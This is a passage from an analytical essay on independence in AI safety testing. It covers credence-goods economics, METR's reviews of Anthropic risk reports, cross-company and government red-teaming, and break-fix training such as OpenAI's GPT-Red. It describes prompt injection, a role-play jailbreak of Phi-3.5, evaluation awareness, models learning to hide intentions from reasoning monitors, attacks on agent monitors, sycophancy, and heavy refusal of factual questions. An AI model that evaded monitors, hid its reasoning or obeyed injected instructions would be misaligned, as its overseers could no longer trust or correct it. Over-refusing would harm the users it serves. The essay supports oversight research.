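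Finally, the studies compare auditors who all depend on their clients, but to different degrees. An auditor who sells no consulting still wants to keep the client, so a study could find no difference between the two groups even if both were too lenient. Research on credit ratings, which Duflo and colleagues cite, comes closer to a comparison with an independent checker. It compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, where investors paid one agency and the companies themselves paid the other. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

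### When the finder sells the repair

A car owner usually has the opposite worry, that the mechanic will find too much. Economists call repairs a *credence good*, a term that Darby and Karni introduced in 1973 for things whose quality the buyer may be unable to judge even after using them. The seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs.

*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) distinguishes three ways such a seller can fail the buyer. Suppose a security firm tests and repairs the medical chatbot. *Undertreatment* would mean blocking one dangerous sentence when the chatbot needs retraining. *Overtreatment* would mean retraining it when a new line in its instructions would be enough. *Overcharging* would mean adding the line and billing for retraining. The maker may discover undertreatment when the dangerous answers continue, but after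 overtreatment or overcharging the chatbot works, so the maker has no obvious reason to complain.

The seller's temptation to recommend the wrong repair depends on the profit from each one. Say a new instruction costs the firm $5,000 and sells for $10,000, while retraining costs $60,000 and sells for $100,000. The firm earns $5,000 from the instruction and $40,000 from retraining, so it earns more by always recommending retraining. If retraining sold for $65,000, both repairs would earn $5,000, and the firm would have no financial reason to recommend the wrong one.

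Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that a market can push sellers towards earning equal profits on each repair without any regulation. If buyers know a firm's costs, they can tell which repair is more profitable and expect the firm to always recommend it, so they won't pay as much for its services. For this to work, buyers must have similar needs, stay with the firm that made the diagnosis, and be able to verify which repair they received. A legal duty to fix the problem can replace the last condition. Buyers must also know the seller's costs, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer concede is a very strong assumption. An AI company might know what retraining should cost, but a hospital that had bought a chatbot probably wouldn't.

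Sellers often recommend more than the customer needs. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) describes a field experiment in which one patient who needed no dental treatment visited 180 Swiss dentists, and 50 of them (28%) recommended treatment. Dentists did so significantly more often when the patient appeared to have low socioeconomic status. The experiment had no comparison group of dentists who would earn nothing from the treatment, so some of the 50 may just have been mistaken or cautious.

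A laboratory experiment by Greiner and colleagues (2017), which Balafoutas and Kerschbamer also report, did vary who sold the treatment. Participants played doctors and patients. In one version, the same doctor recommended a treatment and was paid for it. In the other, one doctor recommended the treatment and another provided it. Separation reduced overtreatment by 26% but increased undertreatment by 19%. Overall efficiency rose by only 5%, which could be due to chance.

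Taking away the profit from repairs therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate diagnosis. Other experiments in the same review similarly found that doctors tended to provide too much care when they were paid for each service and too little when they were paid a fixed sum per patient. An AI tester who is paid the same fee whatever they find may have no reason to exaggerate flaws, but may also have no financial reason to keep looking for them.

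Bester and Dahm (2015), in *Credence Goods, Costly Diagnosis, and Subjective Evaluation*, propose a way to reward effort that the customer can't see. In their model, the customer hires one expert to diagnose the problem and another to treat it. Suppose the customer pays $100 in total for a cheap repair. The finder might get $60 and the fixer $40 if the repair works, and the reverse if it fails. The finder then has a reason to diagnose carefully, and the customer saves nothing by lying about the result. If one expert did both jobs, cutting that expert's pay after a failure would give the customer a reason to report failures falsely. However, the fixer earns more when the repair fails. This does no harm in the model, where only the finder can shirk, but an engineer who decides how thoroughly to retrain a chatbot would have a financial reason to do it badly.

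Separation also wastes more time when finding and fixing require much of the same work. A mechanic who has taken an engine apart to find the fault can replace the broken part at once, but a second mechanic would have to take it apart again. Suppose a separate fixer has to repeat 20 of the 30 hours a tester spent tracing a chatbot flaw to its cause. Suppose also that a firm doing both jobs would sell a needless 40-hour repair to one client in four, an average of ten wasted hours per client. Separation would then add 20 hours of work per client and avoid only ten. If a clear report cut the repeated work to two hours, separation would save a net eight hours per client.

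The balance probably varies by flaw. A tester can find a phrasing that draws a dangerous answer without knowing how the developer will fix it, but tracing that answer back to a bad batch of training examples is most of the repair.

### Doctors who sold the drugs they prescribed

Prescribing a drug and dispensing it involve little shared work, so they should be easy to separate. Until 1997, doctors in Taiwan could do both, and the national insurer paid them much more for drugs than the drugs cost them. The government then began to bar clinics from dispensing drugs, one area at a time, but it exempted clinics that had an on-site pharmacy with a licensed pharmacist.

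Chen, Gertler and Yang (2013), in *Moral Hazard and Economies of Scope in Physician Ownership of Complementary Medical Services*, used a random sample of insurance claims from 1997 to 2000 to compare clinics that had no pharmacy before the reform with exempt clinics in the same municipalities. At the clinics without a pharmacy, the share of visits that ended in a prescription fell by 1.4 percentage points and the cost of each prescription fell by 3.8%, which together cut drug spending by about 5%. Doctors ordered slightly more diagnostic tests, which they could still sell, and the clinics' total costs fell by only 1.3%.

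Across all clinics, including those that were already exempt, spending on drugs fell by just 1.7%. After the reform, close to 40% of the clinics without a pharmacy added one, which exempted them from it. Demand for pharmacists was so strong that their average monthly salary rose from $625 to $1,870 between 1997 and 2001.

Chen and colleagues estimate that owning a pharmacy led doctors to prescribe 7.6% more drugs. They found no medical benefit. Patients with diabetes or high blood pressure were no more likely to keep taking their medicines when the clinic had its own pharmacy, and patients had no fewer preventable complications.

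An earlier study of the first cities to adopt the reform found a much larger effect, with drug spending at affected clinics about 12% lower. It followed the clinics for less than a year and counted as affected only those that had not hired a pharmacist. Chen and colleagues followed clinics for longer and still counted them as affected if they later added a pharmacy. The earlier figure is closer to the effect of separating the two jobs, although clinics that did not hire a pharmacist may have been less interested in selling drugs. The later figure is a better estimate of the effect when a government orders separation but leaves clinics a way to avoid it.

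Neither study could show whether the missing prescriptions had been unnecessary, but there is some evidence from South Korea that such prescriptions often are. *Prohibiting physicians from dispensing drugs reduces overall drug use and inappropriate prescribing* reports that after the country banned doctors from dispensing drugs in 2000, they prescribed fewer antibiotics for viral illnesses, which antibiotics can't cure.

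### How AI testers are likely to lean

The table applies these findings to AI by analogy. It also separates the search for flaws from the retest, because a tester's interests can change after a repair.

| Who tests the chatbot | What they stand to gain | Likely bias in the search | Likely bias in the retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house combined team | A release on time and less repair work | Reports too few flaws, especially ones that would delay the release | Too favourable, because the team is judging its own repair |
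| Hired evaluator | Another contract from the developer | Reports too few flaws or plays them down | Too favourable, though it has no repair of its own to defend |
| Security firm that sells tests and fixes | Paid repairs, then a satisfied client | Reports too many flaws or exaggerates them | Too favourable, because the firm is judging what it sold |

The in-house team could have the opposite bias if managers reward it for the number of flaws it fixes. It might report dozens of trivial flaws that take five minutes each and put off a serious one that would take a month. A hired evaluator may also worry about its reputation with other clients, which would weaken its bias. Duflo and colleagues think that reputation matters more in markets with only a few large auditors, but they point out that American financial auditing and credit ratings were highly concentrated and still had serious problems.

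The security firm's two biases together can make its work look far better than it is. Suppose the chatbot has 20 dangerous phrasings and the firm's repair removes five. If the firm counts ten harmless answers as dangerous before the repair and overlooks seven real dangers afterwards, it will report a fall from 30 to eight, a 73% improvement when the true figure is 25%. The company could avoid much of this error by letting the firm find and fix the flaws but having someone else do the retest, which doesn't require knowing what caused the flaws.

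A known bias also makes some results more believable than others. Suppose half of 200 chatbots are unsafe. A hired evaluator that wants to please its clients passes 90 of the 100 safe ones and 60 of the 100 unsafe ones, so a chatbot it passes still has a 40% chance of being unsafe. A firm that wants to sell repairs passes only 50 of the safe chatbots and five of the unsafe ones, so the chance after a pass is about 9%. The evaluator's fails are more believable than the repair firm's, because 80% of the chatbots it fails are unsafe, compared with about 66% of those the repair firm fails.

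The hospital can make this adjustment only if it knows how the tester earns its money. A ban on selling tests and fixes together might make that harder to see if security firms responded by moving their repair business into a company with another name. Some Taiwanese doctors seem to have done something similar by secretly owning pharmacies registered to a pharmacist. Chen and colleagues cite a researcher who looked for pharmacies that got at least 70% of their prescriptions from a single clinic, and estimated that 3.6% of clinics used one. A regulator could similarly check whether nearly all of an AI testing firm's clients buy their repairs from the same company.

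## Outside reviews of AI companies' own safety assessments

An AI company's claim that its models are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe is hard to check because it rests on a long argument and on evidence, most of which only the company has. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes such arguments as *risk reports*. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of them. Its reviewers mostly read the company's argument, ask for the evidence behind it and point out weak reasoning, rather than search the models for flaws. The reviews therefore mainly help readers judge whether to believe the company, but they have also exposed mistakes that Anthropic then corrected.

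### Four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered the risk that a model might deliberately undermine the people using it, for example by planting weaknesses in code. In March 2026, METR reviewed a similar report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) covered the risk that AI could take over research and development (R&D) and speed it up beyond anyone's control. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) covered the same risk for the models Anthropic had in July.

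| Review | Anthropic's claim | METR's verdict | What Anthropic had missed or misstated |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | The risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low but not negligible | Agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage is low | How much training had pushed the models to tidy up their written reasoning |
| March 2026 | The risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6's own misbehaviour is very low but not negligible | Agreed, but found several supporting claims weak | Some minor misbehaviour that its assessment did not catch |
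| May 2026 | The risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating R&D is very low | Agreed, but found the evidence inadequate | One missing survey answer, which it counted as a "no" |
| November 2026 | The risk from automated R&D is low, and AI has not yet doubled the speed of research | Agreed that the risk was low | The models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold |

The mistake in October 2025 concerned the reasoning that models write out before they answer. Developers read this reasoning to catch a model planning something harmful. But if training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to stop writing them down while still acting on them. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not put this kind of pressure on the models' reasoning. Anthropic first indicated that the pressure was negligible. When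 METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that it may not have been, and revised parts of its report.

An internal reviewer might have asked the same question. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published the company's case alongside two reviews, one by METR and one by other Anthropic staff. The two reviews overlapped in time, so it is unclear whether the internal reviewers would have found the problem on their own.

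In March 2026, METR was mainly worried about *evaluation awareness*, in which a model recognises a test and behaves better during it. METR also noted some low-severity misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and suspected that there was more. This reasoning resembles capture-recapture, which uses the overlap between two samples to estimate how much both missed.

The survey in the May review is the clearest example of a company misreading its own evidence. Opus 4.6 was too good for most of Anthropic's tests of independent work, so the company relied mainly on the opinions of 16 employees. It asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. The result would have looked the same whether all 16 put the chance at 40% or at zero.

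Five of the 16 participants first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had grown more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It concluded that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. METR then learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR treated this as a significant issue in its original review but dropped it from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the wording.

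Contacting only those five employees could also have biased the result. If two employees misread the question, and one gave too alarming an answer while the other gave too reassuring a one, a company that calls back only the people with alarming answers will correct only the first mistake. METR saw only summaries of the conversations, but had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

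The November disagreement was over how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic publicly described the speed-up as considerable, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The company was less certain in an unpublished version of its report. Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also called a figure above two plausible. METR used figures from the unpublished version to calculate that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

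The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a twofold speedup in progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, gave her personal opinion that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share offering that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models, so the filing doesn't settle whether the July models had crossed it.

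### Why METR agreed with conclusions it thought poorly supported

METR accepted the main conclusion in every review. In October 2025 it graded 16 claims, agreeing with 14 and mostly agreeing with the other two. These results may reflect well on Anthropic, or they may mean that METR is a lenient reviewer.

The May review is evidence against METR being too gentle. With only the evidence in Anthropic's report, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6, and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating an important field of research. METR similarly said in March that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

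A few uneventful months of public use are good evidence about what a model can do. If Opus 4.6 could replace a junior researcher, some of its many users would probably have noticed. Those months are much weaker evidence about the risk of catastrophe, because a model with a 1% chance of causing one in its first three months would still have a 99% chance of not causing one in that time. This evidence is also available only after the company has decided to release the model, and a model that only employees use produces no public record. To assess a model before release or during internal use, a reviewer has to rely on the company's own evidence, which METR found inadequate in May.

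METR's criticism also improves the reports it reviews. An early version of its 2025 review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three significant and nine minor, mostly because Anthropic had dealt with the others. These fixes help readers of the finished report but hide how well Anthropic had assessed itself without help. In 2026 METR began publishing two reviews, one of the report as first received and one that accounts for Anthropic's changes, and it recommends reading the first.

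How well the company does without outside help matters because outsiders review only some of its work. METR did not review the February report's sections on chemical and biological weapons, for which it lacks the expertise. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, the company later disclosed an eleven-month gap, which it had not noticed earlier, in a classifier (an automatic filter) relevant to those weapons. The commentary also counts 186 pages in the August report, so outsiders would need to do a lot of work to review it all thoroughly. According to its table of contents, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's review of one risk assessment. Claude may well spot errors in the argument, but it has the same developer, and presumably many of the same blind spots, as the models that the assessment covers.

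### Rival companies and government testers

METR's reviewers started from Anthropic's account of its own models. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tried something closer to an independent search for flaws, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models. To make testing easier, both companies relaxed some of the models' external safeguards. They published their results on 27 August.

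Anthropic reported that OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, behaved at least as well as Claude overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. It also found some sycophancy in nearly all the models, including its own. OpenAI reported that Claude was good at obeying a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but easier than o3 to trick into breaking its rules. Claude declined to answer up to 70% of a set of factual questions. OpenAI's reasoning models answered more of them but also got more wrong.

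The results on factual questions show that a rival can contribute a different standard as well as extra effort. Claude gave fewer wrong answers but OpenAI's models gave more useful ones, so which did better depends on what a company counts. Each developer had trained its models according to its own idea of a good answer, and a tester with a different idea is more likely to notice what that training made worse. A rival also understands the technology and has no reason to flatter the product.

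But rivals have other reasons to go easy on each other. A company that publishes harsh findings can expect the same treatment when its own model is reviewed, and it may lose access to the other company's models. In August 2025, before the results came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude over what it said were breaches of its terms, though it told Wired that it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests. The exercise also tested models after their release, and the published results don't show how many of the problems the model's developer already knew about, so they can't show how many extra flaws this kind of separation finds.

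There is better evidence that government testers find things developers have missed. In September 2025, OpenAI said the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found two security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf. OpenAI's engineers at first thought other protections made the weaknesses useless to an attacker. The government testers combined the weaknesses with an attack on the model itself and got past those protections about half the time. A skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

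In the Lucent inspections, the programmer who wrote the code had a large say in what counted as a true defect, and something similar nearly happened here. The engineers knew the product better than the testers did, which led them to underrate the flaw. They changed their minds only after a working attack. The quick repair also suggests that passing a flaw from one organisation to another need not be slow when the finder can demonstrate it and the fixer is expecting the report.

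The UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse over the same summer and sent more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI had given it unreleased versions of the safeguards and models with some protections switched off. In response, OpenAI made engineering fixes, changed how it enforced its rules and trained its filters further. Anthropic says it restructured some of its safeguards after government testers found a way round them that worked on many kinds of request.

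These accounts come from the companies themselves, which had chosen to cooperate. If a developer ignored a government report, the public might never find out. The cases are good evidence that the arrangement can work, but not of how often it does.

### Access, time and the right to delete

The company decides what an outside reviewer sees and for how long. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) carried out a fifth review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they describe as relatively lightweight. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the investigation behind the November review, was far more thorough. The table compares the terms of these projects with those of two earlier reviews.

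| METR's project | Time | What METR could examine | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 review | 10 weeks | The full report, written answers and one formal employee interview | It checked the text before publication and changed nothing |
| May 2026 review | 7 weeks to the final draft | Unpublished supplements and written answers | It could veto publication or redact, and did neither |
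| October 2026 review | Not stated | Only the company's internal report | It could veto publication or redact, and did neither |
| November 2026 assessment | 11 weeks | Internal data and about 15 interviews | It could redact, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The pattern suggests that access alone won't solve the credibility problem. Anthropic didn't use its power to redact when METR had relatively little to reveal, but redacted heavily once METR had seen the company's most sensitive data. METR could form a much better-informed opinion than before, but readers had to take more of it on trust.

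Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment for 11 weeks, or roughly half a year's work for one person. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR had not reached any conclusion on the question, so there is no sign that Anthropic was suppressing an unwelcome result. But managerial independence, as IEEE defines it, requires the checkers to choose what they examine, and here the company removed a subject.

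METR also depended on one of Anthropic's own measures, the company's version of a public index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Using this index, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models are. IEEE asks checkers who share a tool with the developer to examine the tool for errors, and METR did so. Its alternative methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, so the company's choice of index could greatly affect the result.

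Outsiders who find flaws also can't always see whether the company fixed them. METR reports that one of its employees spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company, and found several new vulnerabilities. A similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, which METR ran with Redwood Research, another AI safety group, also found weaknesses. OpenAI says it has repaired those that affected its working systems, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR has not verified this. Outsiders searched for the flaws, but OpenAI was responsible for both the repairs and any retesting.

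Finally, the company usually decides whether a review happens at all. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, was entitled to request an outside review of the August report but had not done so. METR's reviews went ahead because Anthropic wanted them. METR said the methods in its 2025 review would not withstand a developer trying to game the process, and such a developer probably wouldn't invite METR in.

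### The argument over the November redactions

Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is both commercial and safety-related, because anything that helps a rival catch up costs Anthropic money and may also hasten the dangers that the assessment was about. An outsider can't tell which motive mattered more, because both lead to the same deletions.

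METR responded by explaining as precisely as it could what was missing. It had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The missing items included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR said the public would have to rely on its judgment more than was ideal. It also warned that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, which is a reason to suspect evaluators in general complain less than they would like.

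METR accepts some redactions. In 2025 Anthropic asked it to comment publicly on what the company had cut from the sabotage report. METR considered the scope of the cuts, the reasons given for them, the balance between secrecy and openness, and whether the cuts affected any of its disagreements. It found that they were small and reasonable, and that publishing the missing details would have done little good or even some harm. In early 2026 METR ran a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions.

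In November, by contrast, the missing evidence was what had persuaded METR. Much of it also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to read it. A trusted witness could have reported what the evidence showed if it had pointed clearly one way, but readers lose more when they can't see evidence that competent people could interpret differently.

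Six weeks earlier, Cotra had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) for publishing as much of the evidence as possible. She wrote that readers would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but would not have to trust their judgment on hard scientific questions. Openness would also make it easier to tell good evaluators from weak ones, and harder for companies to get away with hiring friendly ones. Cotra accepts that full openness is impossible. When METR investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, it described its methods but did not publish its prompts.

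In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report. He also endorsed a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the redacted material.

A less drastic option is to add a second evaluator. Nobody outside Anthropic and METR can repeat METR's assessment of deleted evidence the way a college engineer in Gujarat could repeat an auditor's measurement. A government institute could examine the same material under the same secrecy rules and write down its own estimate before seeing METR's. Anthropic's rivals would learn nothing new, and the public would find out whether two independent evaluators had reached similar conclusions.

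### Evaluators with a desk in the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and Anthropic signed the White House accord. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the team has six members, with company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can still require redactions of some sensitive findings.

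Anthropic reasons that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore shows the evidence to evaluators, who report their conclusions to the public. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes how such evaluators, unlike ordinary outsiders, could watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about its release, question employees directly and report incidents.

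If this works as described, it should help most with flaws that leave no trace in the finished product. For example, the maker of the medical chatbot might skip a safety test to meet a deadline. An evaluator working on site might discover that decision, but a pharmacist who questions the public version later can't.

Working so closely with a company can also weaken an evaluator's independence. People who share an office and tools tend to pick up the same assumptions, and an evaluator may come to want a job at the company. METR disclosed that during its assessment, one team member discussed a role with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without this conflict checked that person's work. Disclosure lets readers take such conflicts into account, but a company that keeps hiring the best evaluators could still weaken outside scrutiny without meaning to.

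It is not yet clear who pays these evaluators. METR took no money from Anthropic for the assessment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. It was therefore far more financially independent than an auditor paid by its client. But it still depends on Anthropic for access, since an evaluator of leading AI models has little to evaluate if developers stop granting it access.

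Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, will lead work that includes testing Claude models and their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. At an assumed $500,000 a year per evaluator, one company's share would pay for about 400 people, compared with the two and a half who worked on METR's assessment. More evaluators could search far more of Anthropic's work, which is where METR's small team is weakest.

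Accenture also has a large interest in Claude's success. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with a practice built around Claude and said about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on it. Anthropic's own standard is that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is a huge firm with many other clients, so it may meet that standard. But a harsh report on Claude could hurt sales of Accenture's own Claude services. Accounting firms that sold advice to the companies they audited were in a similar position. However, Accenture would suffer if it installed an unsafe product for its customers, so it has some reason to want accurate results as well as favorable ones.

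Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation, what embedded evaluators should see, or how they should report. Until someone does, an "embedded evaluator" could be a nonprofit that takes no fee or a business partner with many other reasons to stay on good terms with the company, and readers would need to find out which kind it is.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

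Evaluators also depend on what employees are willing to tell them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, citing a "breach of trust". The Associated Press covered the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and it said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and that he replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

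The public record doesn't show who is right. A company with valuable secrets needs rules about who may share them, and METR accepts such rules when it signs a nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI could have had good grounds to dismiss the researchers if they broke reasonable rules, however useful their work was. But if they were only doing what an outside evaluation requires, OpenAI punished them for helping the outside evaluators.

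In either case, the researchers lacked managerial independence. They worked for the company whose models they examined, and it wrote the rules on what they could disclose and decided whether they had broken those rules. In-house researchers can't fully meet IEEE's standard, but a company could bring them closer to it by agreeing in writing, before an evaluation starts, what staff may tell the evaluator. It could also let someone outside the management whose products are under review, such as a board committee, rule on any alleged breach.

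Such protection would matter even if nobody else lost a job. In 2025, METR tried to verify Anthropic's answers by asking to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it finished its review. With so few people to talk to, an evaluator can lose its only inside check on a company's answers if one employee decides that speaking isn't worth the risk.

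## What a safety result is worth when the red team also fixed the system

Outsiders review only part of what AI companies publish about safety, so readers often have to judge a company's result without outside review. If the same team found and fixed the flaws, its result can be good evidence that those flaws are gone. But it is weak evidence about undiscovered flaws unless the team also ran a fresh test.

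### How developers break and fix their own models

*Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues, 2024) is an early account of such work at Microsoft. It describes a "break-fix" cycle for Phi-3, a family of small language models. A safety training team collected examples of good and bad answers, trained the models on them and used standard tests to pick promising versions. Microsoft's central red team then attacked those versions, and the trainers turned its findings into new training data for the next cycle.

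Phi-3's red team and trainers both worked at Microsoft, but the red team worked independently and took its list of harms from a company-wide standard. After several rounds of red teaming and further training, the models produced 75% less harmful content on average. But Microsoft measured this on prompts the red team had used, and the trainers had been working from the red team's findings, so the measurement was closer to a retest than a fresh test. The red team later tried a role-playing conversation on a newer model, Phi-3.5-MoE, which produced violent and sexual content, fake news and hate speech in all the languages tested.

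OpenAI has since joined the two jobs much more closely. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI model that OpenAI trained to attack its other models. The model, also called GPT-Red, mostly uses *prompt injection*, which means hiding instructions in something a model reads, such as an email or a web page, to make that model do something its user doesn't want. During training, GPT-Red earned a reward when an attack worked, and the defending models earned one when they ignored the attack and finished their task. OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6, its latest model at the time, on GPT-Red's attacks and used GPT-Red again to test it.

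| | Phi-3 (2024) | GPT-5.6 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who found the flaws | Microsoft's central red team | GPT-Red, which OpenAI built |
| Who fixed them | Microsoft's safety training team | OpenAI, by training on GPT-Red's attacks |
| Who tested the repair | Microsoft, on prompts its red team had used | OpenAI, with GPT-Red and with older attacks written by people |

### What a combined team gains

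A combined team can work quickly. In *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting*, Morasso, Hameed and colleagues (2026) built a tool that attacks language models while posing as different people, such as a doctor or a curious student. They then trained three models to resist the attacks it had found. Training took less than three hours for two of the models and about nine for the third. A company waiting two weeks for an outsider's report could complete dozens of such training runs.

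The team also knows more about each flaw. GPT-Red sometimes had access to every step a defending model took after an attack, and often to the probability the model had assigned to each word, whereas an outsider using a public chatbot sees only the reply.

This knowledge can help the team fix the cause of a flaw. Morasso and colleagues' tool recorded the tactics behind each successful attack, such as role-play or deliberate misspelling, and they trained the models to name the tactic when refusing, hoping the models would learn to recognise it instead of memorising particular sentences. The makers of the medical chatbot could similarly teach it to be careful whenever a user claims to have someone's approval, whether from a doctor, a pharmacist or a cousin who works in a hospital.

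Wallace and colleagues also have experimental evidence that finding and fixing can improve each other. They trained a smaller model as a defender against three kinds of attacker: one that never learned, one that never learned but could test and revise its attacks, and one that trained alongside the defender. The defender that faced the third kind improved fastest and became the most robust on tests kept out of its training. When the researchers trained only the attacker, it became good at beating the defender it had practised on but was worse against others.

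Repairing defects between searches brought no reliable gain at Lucent, where reviewers rarely found the same defects, but AI attackers are more likely to repeat themselves. OpenAI's attackers often settled on a narrow style unless they faced several different defenders, and they moved on to new kinds of attack once the defender had learned to resist the old ones.

None of these advantages strictly requires the same people to do both jobs. An outsider's finding can lead to a fast fix, as it did with OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. An outside team with daily access to new versions and internal records could have most of the other advantages too, but companies rarely give outsiders that much access.

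### Three tests of one repair

Suppose the medical chatbot's combined team tries 500 prompts and finds 200 that draw dangerous answers. The team trains the chatbot on those 200 prompts. The chatbot then undergoes three tests.

| Test after the repair | Failures | Rate | What the rate measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 200 prompts that had failed | 4 | 2% | Whether the team fixed what it found |
| 200 fresh prompts from the same team | 30 | 15% | Whether the repair covers other attacks this team can think of |
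| 200 fresh prompts from a new team | 50 | 25% | How the chatbot copes with people who have different ideas or skills |

All three rates can be correct, and the company could truthfully announce only that it had fixed 98% of the dangerous prompts.

The fixers had seen only the 200 old prompts. A crude filter that blocked those exact sentences would reduce the first rate to zero and barely change the other two. Fitting a repair to the test therefore usually distorts only the first rate, the 2%.

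A fresh test can still give misleading results. If the team trains the chatbot on the 30 new failures and runs the same 200 prompts again, the failure rate may also drop to 2% and mean just as little. The team could also try ten versions of the repair and release whichever one happened to do best on those prompts. People who know what a repair covers may also unintentionally write prompts it can handle. Writing the fresh prompts before the repair avoids the last problem.

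The failure rates after the repair should also be compared with the rate before it. The 200 old prompts all failed before the repair because the team had selected them for failing. In total, 200 of the team's 500 prompts failed (40%), so a rate of 15% on fresh prompts is an improvement of more than 60%. But if the team had needed 1,300 prompts to find 200 failures, the original rate would also have been about 15%, and the repair would have done nothing for prompts the fixers hadn't seen. The company should therefore publish the number of prompts it tried as well as the number that failed. The new team should also test its prompts on the old version of the chatbot.

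The gap between the two teams is harder to interpret. The new team may have thought of dangers the first one overlooked, been better at attacking, or picked harder subjects. With only 200 prompts each, the true gap could be from about 2 to 18 points. None of the three rates measures how often a real patient would get a dangerous answer, since red teams write harder prompts than patients do.

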